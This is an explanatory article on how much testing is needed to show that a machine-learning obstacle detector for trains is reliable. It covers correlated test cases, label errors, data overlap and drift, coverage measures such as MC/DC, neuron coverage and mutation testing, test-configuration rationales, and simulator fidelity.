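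Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 observations in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates and stayed less certain for rare situations. They then trained a standard object detector on BDD100K, a large collection of driving pictures, and evaluated it on 10,000 other pictures from the collection. For people, the results included these:

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection probability | Uncertainty |
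|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The overall figure is a good estimate for clear days but a very poor one for foggy mornings. There were only 22 people in the fog, so the true detection probability there could be as high as about 45%, which is still far below 65%. Herd and colleagues say the result would justify either keeping the system out of such fog or prioritizing more tests in it.

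Even the 45% figure is valid only if the 22 people were independent tests. Several of them may have appeared in the same picture, with the same fog and camera. Herd and colleagues treat each person as a separate trial but acknowledge that failures may cluster, for instance among people in dark clothing at night.

Combining the situations again gave an average of 0.653, because the frequencies of the situations came from the same picture collection. A town with more fog at dawn would get a lower figure. The combined estimate was also about 21 times as uncertain as the simple overall estimate, because it accounted for the scarce data in rare situations.

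Each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of situations. Ten conditions produce 1,024 situations, so the railway's 2,995 obstacles would average about three per situation. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping situations hierarchically but have not yet done so.

### Why 3,000 frames are not 3,000 tests

Suppose the maker films 100 obstacles for one second each, at 30 frames a second, and the detector finds the obstacle in all 3,000 frames. Neighbouring frames show the same obstacle in the same light, so a detector that finds it in one frame will almost certainly find it in the next.

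Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If a clip has m frames, and any two of their outcomes have correlation ρ, the variance of the clip's average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent frames. The effective number of tests is therefore

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between frames in the same clip is ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to 3,000 / 15.5, or about 194, independent frames. With ρ = 0.1 they are equivalent to about 770, and with ρ = 1 to 100, the number of clips. Longer clips would barely help at ρ = 0.5, because 100 clips of any length are equivalent to at most 200 independent frames.

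The figure of 194 is an approximation, especially for a test without misses, because the correction formula describes the spread of an average, while the chance of seeing no misses depends on how the misses are grouped. If the detector misses about half the frames in every clip that gives it trouble, a clean record is equivalent to about 194 independent frames. If instead, on average, half the clips pass or fail as a whole and the other half have independent frames, the correlation is also 0.5, but the same record is equivalent to about 1,550 independent frames, so the formula gives the more cautious figure.

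If a test has no misses, the railway also cannot measure how correlated misses are, so the simplest safe rule is to count each clip as one test, as Patel and Jung did with their recordings. This can greatly reduce the number of tests. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a collection for testing how well cameras work with degraded pictures, contains 78,080 frames from only 610 clips of about four seconds each. At 95% confidence, 78,080 independent successes would support a failure rate of at most about 1 in 26,000, while 610 would support only a limit of about 1 in 200.

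Frames would be the wrong test cases to count for the railway even if they were independent, because a collision depends on several missed detections in a row. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception in automated driving, describes a car that repeatedly misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position, gets its speed wrong and turns left in front of it. The safety argument therefore needs to explicitly link errors in single frames to dangerous sequences of errors, and this link can differ between conditions. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations of a car following another vehicle. More frequent detection prevented more collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%, and the length of the gaps between detections mattered much more.

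Whole approaches to an obstacle can be correlated too. If the 12 approaches that the staff manage each day have a correlation of 0.2 because they share the same weather, light and lens condition, the 2,995 approaches provide only as much evidence as about 940 independent ones. The staff can reduce the correlation by changing the obstacle, its position and the time of day between approaches, and by using more than one camera.

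Software can also make tests dependent on each other. Ladkin and Littlewood explain that the simple formulas apply if the program starts each demand from the same initial state, as some protection systems in nuclear power plants do. A detector that tracks objects from frame to frame has a memory, so testers should clear it before each approach and treat everything up to the next reset as one input. But if the train runs all day without a reset, this test would miss any fault that builds up over hours.

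### Running the same input again

Testing a fixed network twice on the same recording adds no evidence, because the output will be the same. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that other machine-learning systems can give different outputs for the same input, either because they make random choices as they run or because somebody has retrained them. Zhou writes about language models in products such as clinical research software, but a train's tracking program would also vary if it used random sampling.

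Suppose the testers play K recordings m times each, and the system fails on recording i with probability pᵢ. The variance of the measured failure rate is

Var = σ² / K + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / (Km),

where σ² is the variance of the pᵢ and measures how much the recordings differ in difficulty, and E[ ] is the average over recordings. Extra runs reduce only the second term.

For example, suppose that 98% of recordings never cause a miss and the other 2% cause a miss half the time, for an average miss rate of 1%. Playing 100 recordings 30 times each estimates that rate with a standard error of 0.71 percentage points, compared with 0.18 for playing 3,000 different recordings once each. The 3,000 repeated runs therefore give about the same precision as 195 different recordings played once. The result for the video frames was almost the same, because repeated runs of one recording are correlated in the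 same way.

Repeated runs help show whether the system handles a particular recording reliably. If it fails on a recording half the time, a single run has a 50% chance of missing the problem, while ten runs have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing it.

### Errors in the labels

Besides noticing every failure, testers must record no false ones, according to Ladkin and Littlewood. Suppose the testers overlook a share a of the real misses, and wrongly record a miss for a share b of the obstacles that the detector found. If the true miss rate is p, they will measure

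(1 − a)p + b(1 − p).

If the detector misses 0.5 obstacles in 1,000 and b is 1 in 1,000, the testers measure about 1.5 misses in 1,000 and reject a detector that misses half as many obstacles as the requirement allows. Rechecking the few recorded misses will correct most of these errors.

Misses that the testers overlook are harder to find because they sit among thousands of recorded successes. The railway can measure how often testers overlook misses by secretly adding known misses to the cases they review. If the testers catch all 59 of these, the railway can claim with 95% confidence that they overlook no more than 1 in 20. It would then need about 3,150 obstacles without a recorded miss instead of 2,995. The planted misses should be as hard to judge as real ones, because easier ones would make the testers seem more reliable than they are.

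Ladkin and Littlewood point out that one failure can also hide another. If the radar stops the train in time, nobody may notice that the camera missed the obstacle. Testers should record what each sensor reported as well as whether the train stopped.

Mislabelled conditions can also distort the estimates. When Herd and colleagues deliberately relabelled some clear-day results as foggy dawn, the estimate for fog soon became too optimistic. If only 22 of the 4,242 people in clear daytime pictures were mislabelled as being in fog, the share of people detected in fog would rise from 23% to about 44%.

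### Overlap with training data and repeated use

A detector that has seen a test obstacle in training may simply have learned that example. If 40% of the 2,995 test recordings were also in the training data, the other 1,797 would only support a claim that the miss rate is below about 1.7 in 1,000. Such overlap can easily happen by accident. If a maker shuffles video frames before dividing them, one frame of a cow may end up in the training set and the next in the test set. Dividing the data by clip is safer, and dividing it by day and place is better still. The maker also has to check for overlap with data from earlier training. The detector that Herd and colleagues used, for example, began as a network trained on COCO, another large picture collection.

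Removing duplicate test cases does not correct a bias that the remaining cases share, such as a lack of snow. Developers commonly split one collection of data into training and evaluation sets. Wiesbrock and Großmann warn that this cannot reveal an imbalance in the collection itself.

A test set also becomes less useful each time developers learn from it, even if they never train on its pictures. Suppose a detector misses 6 of 2,995 test obstacles. The developers study the six, collect similar pictures and retrain, and the new version misses none. Those six were only a sample of the rare cases the original version got wrong, so the new version's true miss rate may still be close to 2 in 1,000.

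The railway can reuse a test set safely if it keeps the obstacles secret and tells the maker only whether each version passed. The maker then learns nothing from a failure that would help tailor the next version to those obstacles, so a version that exceeds the limit is no more likely to pass than it would be on a fresh set. The railway can therefore add up the risks across attempts. If it allows ten attempts, each with a 0.5% risk of passing a version that exceeds the limit, the total risk is at most 5%. Each version must detect all 5,296 obstacles, but the same set can be used for all ten attempts. This calculation no longer holds if the railway reveals how many obstacles a version missed, or which ones.

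### When the world changes after the test

Zhou distinguishes *data drift*, a change in the inputs, from *concept drift*, a change in the correct response to them. The detector discussed earlier misses 1 in 100 grey objects at dusk and 1 in 2,000 other obstacles. It just meets its target when grey objects at dusk make up 5% of obstacles, but misses it at 5.3%. If the railway adds evening trains and the share rises to 10%, the miss rate becomes 1.45 in 1,000, even though the detector hasn't changed.

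Concept drift would occur if the railway had always treated loose tarpaulins as harmless but, after one wrapped round an axle, decided that trains must stop for them. The detector would still ignore tarpaulins, as it had learned to do, and the old test labels for them would be wrong.

The railway can't detect such changes by counting misses, because they are too rare. With 40 dangerous obstacles a year, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 means one miss in 25 years, and 1.45 in 1,000 means one in 17 years. But the railway can monitor the inputs, because it has weather records, timetables and pictures for every hour of operation. If the mix of conditions changes, it can weight the old test results by the new frequencies and check whether they still support the target. This works only for conditions the original test covered, and only where the labels are still correct.

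Adding new results to old ones can hide drift. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their method weights all past observations equally, so an estimate can still have high confidence after performance has changed. In future work, they plan to give older observations less weight.

The system itself can also change without the railway's knowledge. Zhou notes that suppliers of language models periodically release new versions, which can change how a product behaves even when the product's own code stays the same. If the train's detector relied on a model that a supplier could update remotely, the railway might have a flawless test record for a version its trains no longer use.

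## Coverage: what has been exercised and what that proves

A random sample of obstacles can leave out a rare kind. Measuring coverage can reveal this gap, which the number of misses won't show. The tester lists items, such as lines of code or weather conditions, and calculates the share that at least one test has exercised. If a program has ten statements and the tests run five of them, statement coverage is 50%.

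Coverage describes the tests rather than the system, so it can be high even when the system fails too often. Suppose the railway tests one obstacle in each of the twelve combinations of weather and light in its operational design domain. Its coverage is 100%. A detector that misses 1 obstacle in 10, which is a hundred times the limit, would still have a 28% chance of detecting all twelve.

Suppose that 1 in 5,000 obstacles appears on a snowy night, and that the detector misses all of these and no others. Its miss rate is 0.2 in 1,000, well inside the target. The railway's 2,995 random obstacles have a 55% chance of including none from a snowy night, so this detector would probably pass and go into service unable to detect any obstacle on a snowy night.

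### Code coverage in aircraft software

A test can find a programming mistake only if it runs the faulty code. Byun (2022) points out in *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems* that the mistake must also corrupt the program's state, and the effect must reach an observable output.

The strictest code coverage measure in avionics is *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). The tests must use every entry and exit point of the program, give every condition both values and every decision both outcomes, and show that each condition can change its decision by itself.

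The train's software might contain this decision:

brake if (A or B) and C,

where A means that the camera reports an obstacle, B that the radar reports one, and C that the train is moving. Two tests, one with everything true and one with everything false, give each condition and the decision both values, as Verifysoft's *Modified condition/decision coverage* shows for an expression of the same form. But a program that wrongly waited for both sensors to agree would pass them too. MC/DC needs four of the eight possible tests:

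| Test | Camera reports (A) | Radar reports (B) | Train moving (C) | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the camera's report but have different outcomes, so the camera can trigger the brakes by itself. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for the radar, and tests 1 and 4 show that motion also affects the outcome. The program that waits for both sensors fails test 1.

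Four tests still can't catch every mistake. If the programmer wrote "exactly one of A and B" instead of "A or B", the program would pass all four with 100% MC/DC, but the train would not brake when both sensors reported an obstacle. Testers can get some protection by deriving their cases from the requirements and using the code only to check how much of it those cases reached. Byun notes that people in the avionics industry advocate this combination for certification. A tester working from the requirement would probably include the case in which both sensors report an obstacle.

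Hayhurst's *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* links the measure to level A of the aviation guidance DO-178B, the level for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a survey in which many developers called it difficult and exorbitantly expensive.

MC/DC is easy to achieve for a neural network but almost useless. A typical image network multiplies numbers from the picture by stored weights, adds the results, replaces negative sums with zero, and repeats this for each layer. The program runs the same loops for nearly every picture. Its main decision is whether a sum is negative, and a single picture produces both outcomes many thousands of times. One photograph of empty track can therefore bring the network's core code to 100% MC/DC. If the detector later misses a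 fallen branch, it has run the same code, and the error comes from the weights, which a coverage tool treats as data. MC/DC is still useful for the ordinary code around the network, including the braking decision in the table.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

In 2017 the developers of DeepXplore, a tool for testing neural networks, proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is one of the small calculations inside a network, and its output is a number. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input:

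NC = (number of neurons with maximum output > t) / (total number of neurons).

Neuron coverage was meant to reveal untested behaviour by identifying neurons that stay below the threshold throughout a test, much as line coverage identifies unexecuted lines in ordinary software. But a tester can easily reach high neuron coverage. If each neuron exceeds the threshold on a tenth of pictures, independently from one picture to the next, 50 pictures will cover about 99.5% of neurons.

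Researchers responded with finer measures, and the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen. *K-multisection coverage* divides each neuron's range of outputs into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. *Boundary coverage* checks for outputs outside the expected range, and *top-k coverage* identifies the k neurons with the highest outputs in each layer. *Surprise coverage* measures how much the network's internal response to each test input differs from its responses to the training data, then checks how much of the range of differences the tests cover.

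*TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) summarises several early studies in which the simpler measures, neuron and layer coverage, did not correlate significantly with the number of wrong predictions or faults that a test set revealed. One likely reason is that these measures do not record what caused a neuron to respond. A neuron that exceeds its threshold for a cow in sunshine counts as covered, even if the system has never been tested on a cow in snow.

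A more elaborate measure from 2023, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), drops the threshold and measures how much the outputs of neurons in a layer vary, separately and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC does not qualify as a coverage measure because its value can fall when a tester adds tests. In their example, one neuron's outputs of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100, and adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

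NLC's inventors had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with ±5 come first, it rises to 25 and then to 62.5, whereas if the tests with ±10 come first, it goes to 100 and stays there. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

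Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested old and new coverage measures on language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise, so the measures seemed to respond mainly to novelty. They were better at detecting variety, as coverage tracked the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 set-ups and the balance between categories in 30. When a search program used coverage to choose its next inputs, it produced slightly more inputs that fooled the model (4.56% more according to the abstract, 3.35% according to the introduction).

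Language models differ a good deal from a camera network, but the result fits the earlier ones. An unusual picture will often produce unusual neuron outputs whether or not the detector finds the obstacle in it. Low neuron coverage may be a useful hint that a set of test pictures is repetitive, but high coverage gives the railway very little reason to believe the detector is reliable.

### Planting faults to test the tests

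*Mutation testing* measures more directly whether tests catch faults. In ordinary software, a tester makes small changes to copies of a program, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and counts how many of these altered copies, called *mutants*, the tests detect. A test set that misses most planted faults will probably miss real ones too.

TEASMA, the method of Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, applies this to image classifiers in three steps:

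1. **Make the mutants.** A tool alters the trained network, for instance by adding random noise to its weights, disabling or swapping neurons, or removing a layer. The method discards mutants that are too easy to expose, and also those that no training picture exposes.
2. **Learn what a score means for this network.** The method groups the training pictures that the original network gets wrong by their visual features and treats each group as one fault. It then draws many subsets of the training pictures. For each subset, it calculates a mutation score and the share of faults from which the subset contains at least one picture, and fits a curve that predicts the second figure from the first.
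3. **Judge a new test set.** The tester runs the new pictures through the mutants, calculates the score and reads the predicted share of faults from the curve. This needs no labels, so the tester can reject a poor set before paying people to label it.

The mutation score depends heavily on how it is defined. Suppose four pictures show the digits 3, 5, 3 and 7, and the original network reads them all correctly. One mutant misreads the first two, and another misreads all four. If a mutant counts as detected when it misreads at least one picture, the score is 2 out of 2, or 100%. The version that worked best in TEASMA counts how many different digits each mutant misreads. The first mutant misreads two of the ten possible digits and the second misreads three, so the score is 5 out of 20, or 25%.

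Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tried the method on eight combinations of networks and image datasets. Predicted and actual fault detection were closely related, with an R² of at least 0.94 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). The typical prediction error was 9 percentage points, compared with 17 for the better version of surprise coverage. The curve fitted in step 2 was essential, because a test set with a mutation score of 0.8 found about 80% of the faults in one network but only 20% in another.

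These results are much better than those for neuron coverage, but subset size may explain part of the agreement. Larger subsets tend to expose more mutants and also contain pictures from more fault groups. Comparing subsets of equal size would be more convincing.

The method also assumes that the training and test pictures come from similar distributions. If the detector's training pictures included no snow, none of the fault groups would involve snow, and a test set could find "100% of faults" without any snowy pictures. Even a perfect score would only show that the test set can reveal the known kinds of fault, so the railway would still have to run the test and count the detector's misses.

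### Covering the operating conditions

For a railway, test coverage is more useful when measured by situations on the line than by neurons in the model. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the University of York on assuring machine learning, calls for evidence about every defined operating scenario.

The difficulty is that conditions multiply. Suppose the railway distinguishes six kinds of obstacle, four kinds of weather, four kinds of track, three light levels, three speeds and three states of the lens. That gives

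6 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 2,592 combinations.

Testing one obstacle in each combination is feasible but provides very little information about the miss rate in any of them. To show that the detector misses no more than 1 in 100 obstacles in each combination, the railway would need to test 299 obstacles per combination without a miss, or about 775,000 in total.

*Combinatorial testing* shortens the list by requiring only that every pair of values occur together in at least one test. There are 217 such pairs here, and each test covers 15. The railway needs at least 24 tests, because each of the six kinds of obstacle must appear in each of the four kinds of weather. A well-designed set need not be much larger.

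Testing pairs of conditions is sensible if most failures depend on one or two conditions. But the detector may handle a deer at dusk, a deer seen through a wet lens, and dusk with a wet lens, yet fail when all three occur together. There are 54 combinations of obstacle, light and lens, and 24 tests can include at most 24 of them. Covering every set of three conditions takes at least 96 tests.

The score also depends on how detailed the list is. A maker that lists only "dry" and "wet" will reach 100% sooner than one that separates drizzle, heavy rain and snow. If nobody thinks to list chequered tape, testing can still reach 100% without it.

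Byun tries to avoid hand-written lists by training a second network to compress each picture into a few numbers. He divides these numbers into ranges and counts the combinations of ranges that the tests reach. In his experiments, test sets built this way were about as effective as those built with measures of the tested network's internal activity, and measuring coverage took much less computation. However, the compressed numbers have no names such as "rain" or "dusk", and they depend on the pictures used for training. If those pictures contain no snow, the ranges will probably not cover it either.

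### When more tests reveal nothing new

Random tests usually cover many new items at first, then fewer and fewer. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calculates in advance how many tests a tester needs before further tests cover almost nothing new.

They treat it as a learning problem. For each of n items, the tester tries to learn whether every test covers it, no test covers it, or some do and some don't. With three possibilities per item, there are 3ⁿ possible answers, and a standard result from learning theory gives

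m ≥ (1/ε) × (n ln 3 + ln(1/δ)),

where m is the number of random tests. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the chance that the next test contradicts the pattern so far is then no more than ε. A contradiction would be a test that reaches an item no earlier test had reached, or skips one that every earlier test had covered. (The paper prints n³ in places, but its numbers use 3ⁿ.)

Their worked example is a small program that classifies triangles by side length. It has 16 blocks of code, and with ε = δ = 0.1 the bound is 199 tests. When they chose side lengths at random from 1 to 10, the tests had covered every reachable block by test 112, which was the first to produce an equilateral triangle.

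They also checked the formula on larger programs. For 7,198 units of Java code, they ran the calculated number of tests and then twice as many. In 99.7% of the units they could test, doubling the tests changed statement coverage by no more than 10 percentage points. They found much the same for planted faults. In a driving simulator, they compared samples of the calculated size with all 2,400 available runs. Coverage matched in almost every program file, and the largest difference was one percentage point.

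Coverage can level off while it is still low. In one of the simulator's control files, it levelled off at 9%, so 91% of the statements never ran, presumably because the simulated routes did not require them.

Rare cases can also remain untested. If the triangle program received side lengths from 1 to 100, only 1 input in 10,000 would be equilateral. The bound would still be 199 tests, which would have a 2% chance of including one. Walkinshaw and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may be unreliable when a rare input triggers a large part of the code. The chance of seeing something new on the next test is then tiny, even though much of the code is untested.

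The railway can apply the formula to its twelve combinations of weather and light. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, a random sample of 16,180 obstacles is enough for 95% confidence that no more than 1 in 1,000 future obstacles will come from an untested combination. For the full list of 2,592 combinations, the bound rises to about 2.85 million obstacles. These are upper limits, so a smaller sample may be enough, but the formula does not guarantee it.

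The formula also requires all tests to come from the same distribution, so it doesn't apply to searches that use one result to choose the next test. It also doesn't measure whether the system passes. A detector could miss every obstacle, and the tester would still reach the point where further tests covered nothing new.

### From high coverage to "enough testing"

A maker that presents 100% coverage as proof of sufficient testing relies on an argument like this:

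1. The list includes every kind of situation or behaviour that matters for safety.
2. The tests exercised every item on the list.
3. If the system can fail on an item, exercising that item will reveal the failure.
4. The testers noticed every failure, and none remains.
5. Therefore the system is safe enough for use.

A coverage figure shows only how much of a list has been tested. Whether the list is complete depends on the people who wrote it, or on the code they used in place of a list. Byun gives the example of developers who implement half of the requirements and then test every line they have written. Their structural coverage is 100% even though half of the product is missing.

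The third premise is the weakest for machine learning. In ordinary code, a wrong comparison often affects many of the inputs that reach it, so a few well-chosen tests may expose it. A machine-learning detector can recognize 49 out of 50 people in rain at dusk but miss the other because of a dark coat. One test with a person in rain at dusk has a 2% chance of revealing that weakness. Even 59 such tests without a miss would only support the claim that the detector misses at most 1 in 20 people in those conditions.

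A more modest claim for coverage is that test sets with higher coverage tend to find more faults. Byun describes two versions. The *strong coverage hypothesis* holds that this link does not arise merely because larger test sets have higher coverage. The *weak coverage hypothesis* limits the claim to test sets built by the same method. Studies of ordinary software have reached conflicting results, and test set size makes a considerable difference. The evidence on neuron coverage in neural networks is worse still. Even the strong hypothesis could show only that one test set is probably better than another, not that either is good enough to verify a limit of 1 missed obstacle in 1,000.

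The fourth premise depends on reliable labels and careful scoring, which coverage does not provide. None of the premises includes the failure rate that the conclusion requires.

### Finding what nobody tested

Coverage is much better at showing that testing is incomplete than that it is complete. If the railway sorts its 2,995 random obstacles by weather and light and finds none on snowy nights, it has found a gap that a perfect pass record would not reveal. It can then test obstacles on snowy nights, or keep the train in the depot on those nights until it has.

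A list of operating conditions also remains valid when the maker retrains the detector. Byun points out that retraining can change a network's structure completely and make earlier measurements of its neurons useless. Conditions such as snowy nights don't depend on the network, so the railway can keep its list and its check of which conditions the recordings include, but it has to run the new version on those recordings.

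The railway should keep the tests it adds to fill gaps separate from its random sample, since extra hard cases would inflate the measured miss rate. Suppose the detector misses 10 of 299 extra obstacles on snowy nights. It may still meet its overall target, because so few obstacles appear on such nights, but the railway may decide not to run the train then if the detector misses about 1 obstacle in 30.

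## The test configuration and the reasons given for it

Two laboratories could test the same detector on the same list of obstacles and still report different miss rates. The result also depends on the rest of the *test configuration*, which is everything the testers fix for a test. For the detector, it includes these choices:

| Choice | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Model version | A retrained version may detect branches but miss deer. |
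| Threshold | Software that reports anything it rates as 30% likely to be an obstacle, instead of 60%, misses less and raises more false alarms. |
| Camera | A clean new lens gives sharper pictures than one that has been through a winter. |
| Computer | At 144 km/h, an extra half-second of computing costs the train 20 metres. |
| Surrounding software | A rule that requires 6 detections in 12 pictures misses more obstacles than a rule that requires 3. |
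| Place or simulator | Obstacles come into view earlier on a straight test track than on a curve. |
| Test cases and labels | A set full of grey objects at dusk produces more misses. |
| Scoring rule | A report at 50 metres may count as a pass, although the train would hit the obstacle. |

A test dummy's clothing can change the result. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, describes tests of automatic braking in three cars, which drove at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the track in the dark. With 20 lux of light on the crossing, the Mazda CX-5 cut its speed by 84% on average when the dummy wore black. When the testers added reflective strips to the black clothes, the car did not slow down. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. The dummies in IIHS's standard test wear black shirts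 and blue trousers, so a car could do well in that test and still fail to brake for a road worker in reflective clothing.

The software around a model can matter just as much. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same OpenAI model on the same set of puzzle games: 62.7% and 99.9%. The testers used two *harnesses*, the programs that pass each game to the model and manage what it remembers. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the other to see what a model can do with its maker's own features. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW acknowledged that its own coverage had compared the 99.9% with an older model's 7.8% on the standard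 harness.

### What a rationale has to contain

A list of settings doesn't tell the railway whether they were good choices. For that it needs the maker's reasons, and a useful rationale answers these questions:

- What does the test claim to show, for which version, in which conditions, and with what definition of a failure?
- Why did the testers choose these cases, and why this many?
- How does the set-up differ from real use, and does each difference make the system look better or worse than it is?
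- What did the testers leave out?
- What result counts as a pass, and did the testers write that rule down before they started?

Whether each difference makes the test harder or easier than real use determines which results the railway can trust. A pass on a harder test is still good evidence, but a failure may be unfair. If the test is easier, a failure is still informative, but a pass may mean little.

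The maker of the detector might write this:

> We tested the detector on 10,000 obstacles in our validated simulator. The tests covered all weather and light conditions in the operational design domain. The detector found 99.97% of the obstacles, above the required 99.9%.

A stronger rationale could read:

> We claim at 95% confidence that version 4.2, with its threshold at 0.3 and running on the trains' own camera and computer, misses at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous obstacles on the valley line. A miss is any obstacle that the detector does not report at least 600 metres ahead. We drew obstacles and times of day at random from the line's operational profile and staged 4,644 approaches on a closed track, 12 a day for 387 days, so the tests include every season. If the approaches were independent, 2,995 would have been enough, but pilot runs showed a correlation of 0.05 between approaches on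 the same day. The closed track is straight, which makes detection easier, so for approaches that would take place on a curve, we hid the obstacle behind a screen until the distance at which it would come into view. Our dummies do not move, and we do not know whether this makes them easier or harder to detect. We left out road vehicles at level crossings, because a separate system detects them, and dense fog, because the trains do not run in it. This is our first attempt, and we decided before the first approach that a single miss would fail this version.

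The weak rationale reports enough tests. If the obstacles were chosen at random, three misses in 10,000 would support an upper limit of about 0.8 misses per 1,000 at 95% confidence. But the maker doesn't claim that they were, and covering every condition doesn't make them random. The maker also calls the simulator "validated" without giving any measure of how closely the simulator matches the line. The railway can't tell which version the maker tested, what counted as finding an obstacle, or whether the maker stopped at 10,000 because the result looked good.

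The strong rationale may still be wrong. If the true correlation between approaches on the same day is 0.2, the 4,644 approaches are equivalent to only about 1,450 independent ones, which would support a limit of about 2 in 1,000. But the railway can ask for the pilot data and check, and it can also ask for some tests with moving dummies.

### What published guidance asks testers to record

Existing guidance tells testers to give reasons for their tests but leaves the number of tests to them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building the safety case of a learned component. Its stages on verification and deployment set no number of tests, but testers must keep a log that explains why they performed each test, with its bounds and parameters where appropriate, and how they kept the test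 data from the developers. They must also justify that the data are sufficient and that the operating scenarios represent real ones. If they did not test on the target system, they need evidence that the test platform is representative enough. AMLAS does not elaborate on this last requirement, although it is probably the hardest to meet for a simulated test.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) is a technical specification, TS 42119-2, that applies an existing family of software-testing standards to AI. Testers start from the system's risks and choose test practices to suit them. The specification refers them to the document templates in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3 for their records. Neither its abstract nor its introduction gives a number of tests.

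The Australian government's *Statement 26* sets testing criteria for agencies that use AI. Agencies must document their decisions about testing and define what counts as a pass, which may require running a test case several times if the output varies. As part of a strategy for adequate testing, they should consider recording:

- the assumptions behind a virtual environment, and how well its results correlate with the real world
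- how much real-world testing they did, and why they chose those cases
- the statistical significance of the results.

These criteria don't give a number of tests either. That is reasonable, because the number depends on the limit, which general guidance can't specify. But a maker that writes "our budget allowed 500 tests" has also recorded a reason, so the assessor still has to compare the number with the target.

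### Carrying simulator results over to the real line

In a simulator, testers can simulate a person on the track in a snowstorm thousands of times without risk. They then have to show that the detector would behave the same way on a real line. Hawkins and colleagues warn that simulators often leave out sensor noise, such as reflections that confuse a lidar. They recommend testing with the actual system where possible, or at least with some of its real hardware connected to a simulation.

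Different simulators can also give different results for the same test. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran the same lane-keeping software on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. Across their experiments, only 47% of the failures found with a single simulator were valid, meaning they also occurred in the other simulators. Searching with several simulators at once raised that share to 70%.

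Sorokin and colleagues treat a failure in all three simulators as a true defect in the software, and any other failure as specific to a simulator. This saves developers from investigating false defects, but the railway cannot dismiss a miss just because it occurred in only one simulator, since that simulator may be the only one that models glare from wet rails properly.

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of disagreement between a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one. The simple simulator can produce a false failure, which wastes the testers' time, or miss a failure that the detailed one would reveal, which leaves a danger undetected. Their program learns where the two simulators are likely to agree and runs all other scenarios in the detailed one. It found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as testing in the detailed simulator alone.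 These failures were confirmed in the detailed simulator, so the result does not show how many would happen on a road.

To measure agreement with the real world, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose *risk estimation fidelity*. Testers estimate the failure probability once from real tests (θ̂ᵣ) and once from simulated tests (θ̂ₛ). The simulator qualifies if

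P(|θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ| < ε) > 1 − α,

where ε is the largest acceptable difference and 1 − α is the required confidence.

In their invented example, a self-driving car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The testers accept a difference of 2 percentage points and require 95% confidence. The calculation gives only 83%, so the simulator does not qualify. Doubling the simulated runs raises confidence to 91%. More runs reduce the effect of luck but can't correct a bias in the simulator, so the testers improve the simulator. It then produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and just qualifies. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and get a 95% confidence interval of 2.69% to 2.98%.

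That narrow interval applies only to the simulator. A simple way to extend it to the road is to add the accepted difference of 2 percentage points, which gives an upper limit of about 5.0%. The 500 road scenarios alone give about the same limit, so the 50,000 simulated runs hardly lower it. Zhao and colleagues say that combining the two kinds of result properly requires a Bayesian model, which they leave to future work.

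The comparison is even less useful when failures are rare. Suppose the detector misses nothing in 500 real approaches and nothing in 2,000 simulated ones. The two estimates agree, but the real miss rate could still be as high as 6 in 1,000. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of check can certify an inaccurate simulator. To show that the real miss rate is within 0.5 in 1,000 of a simulated rate of zero, the railway would need about 5,990 real approaches without a miss, twice as many as it needs to demonstrate its target without a simulator.

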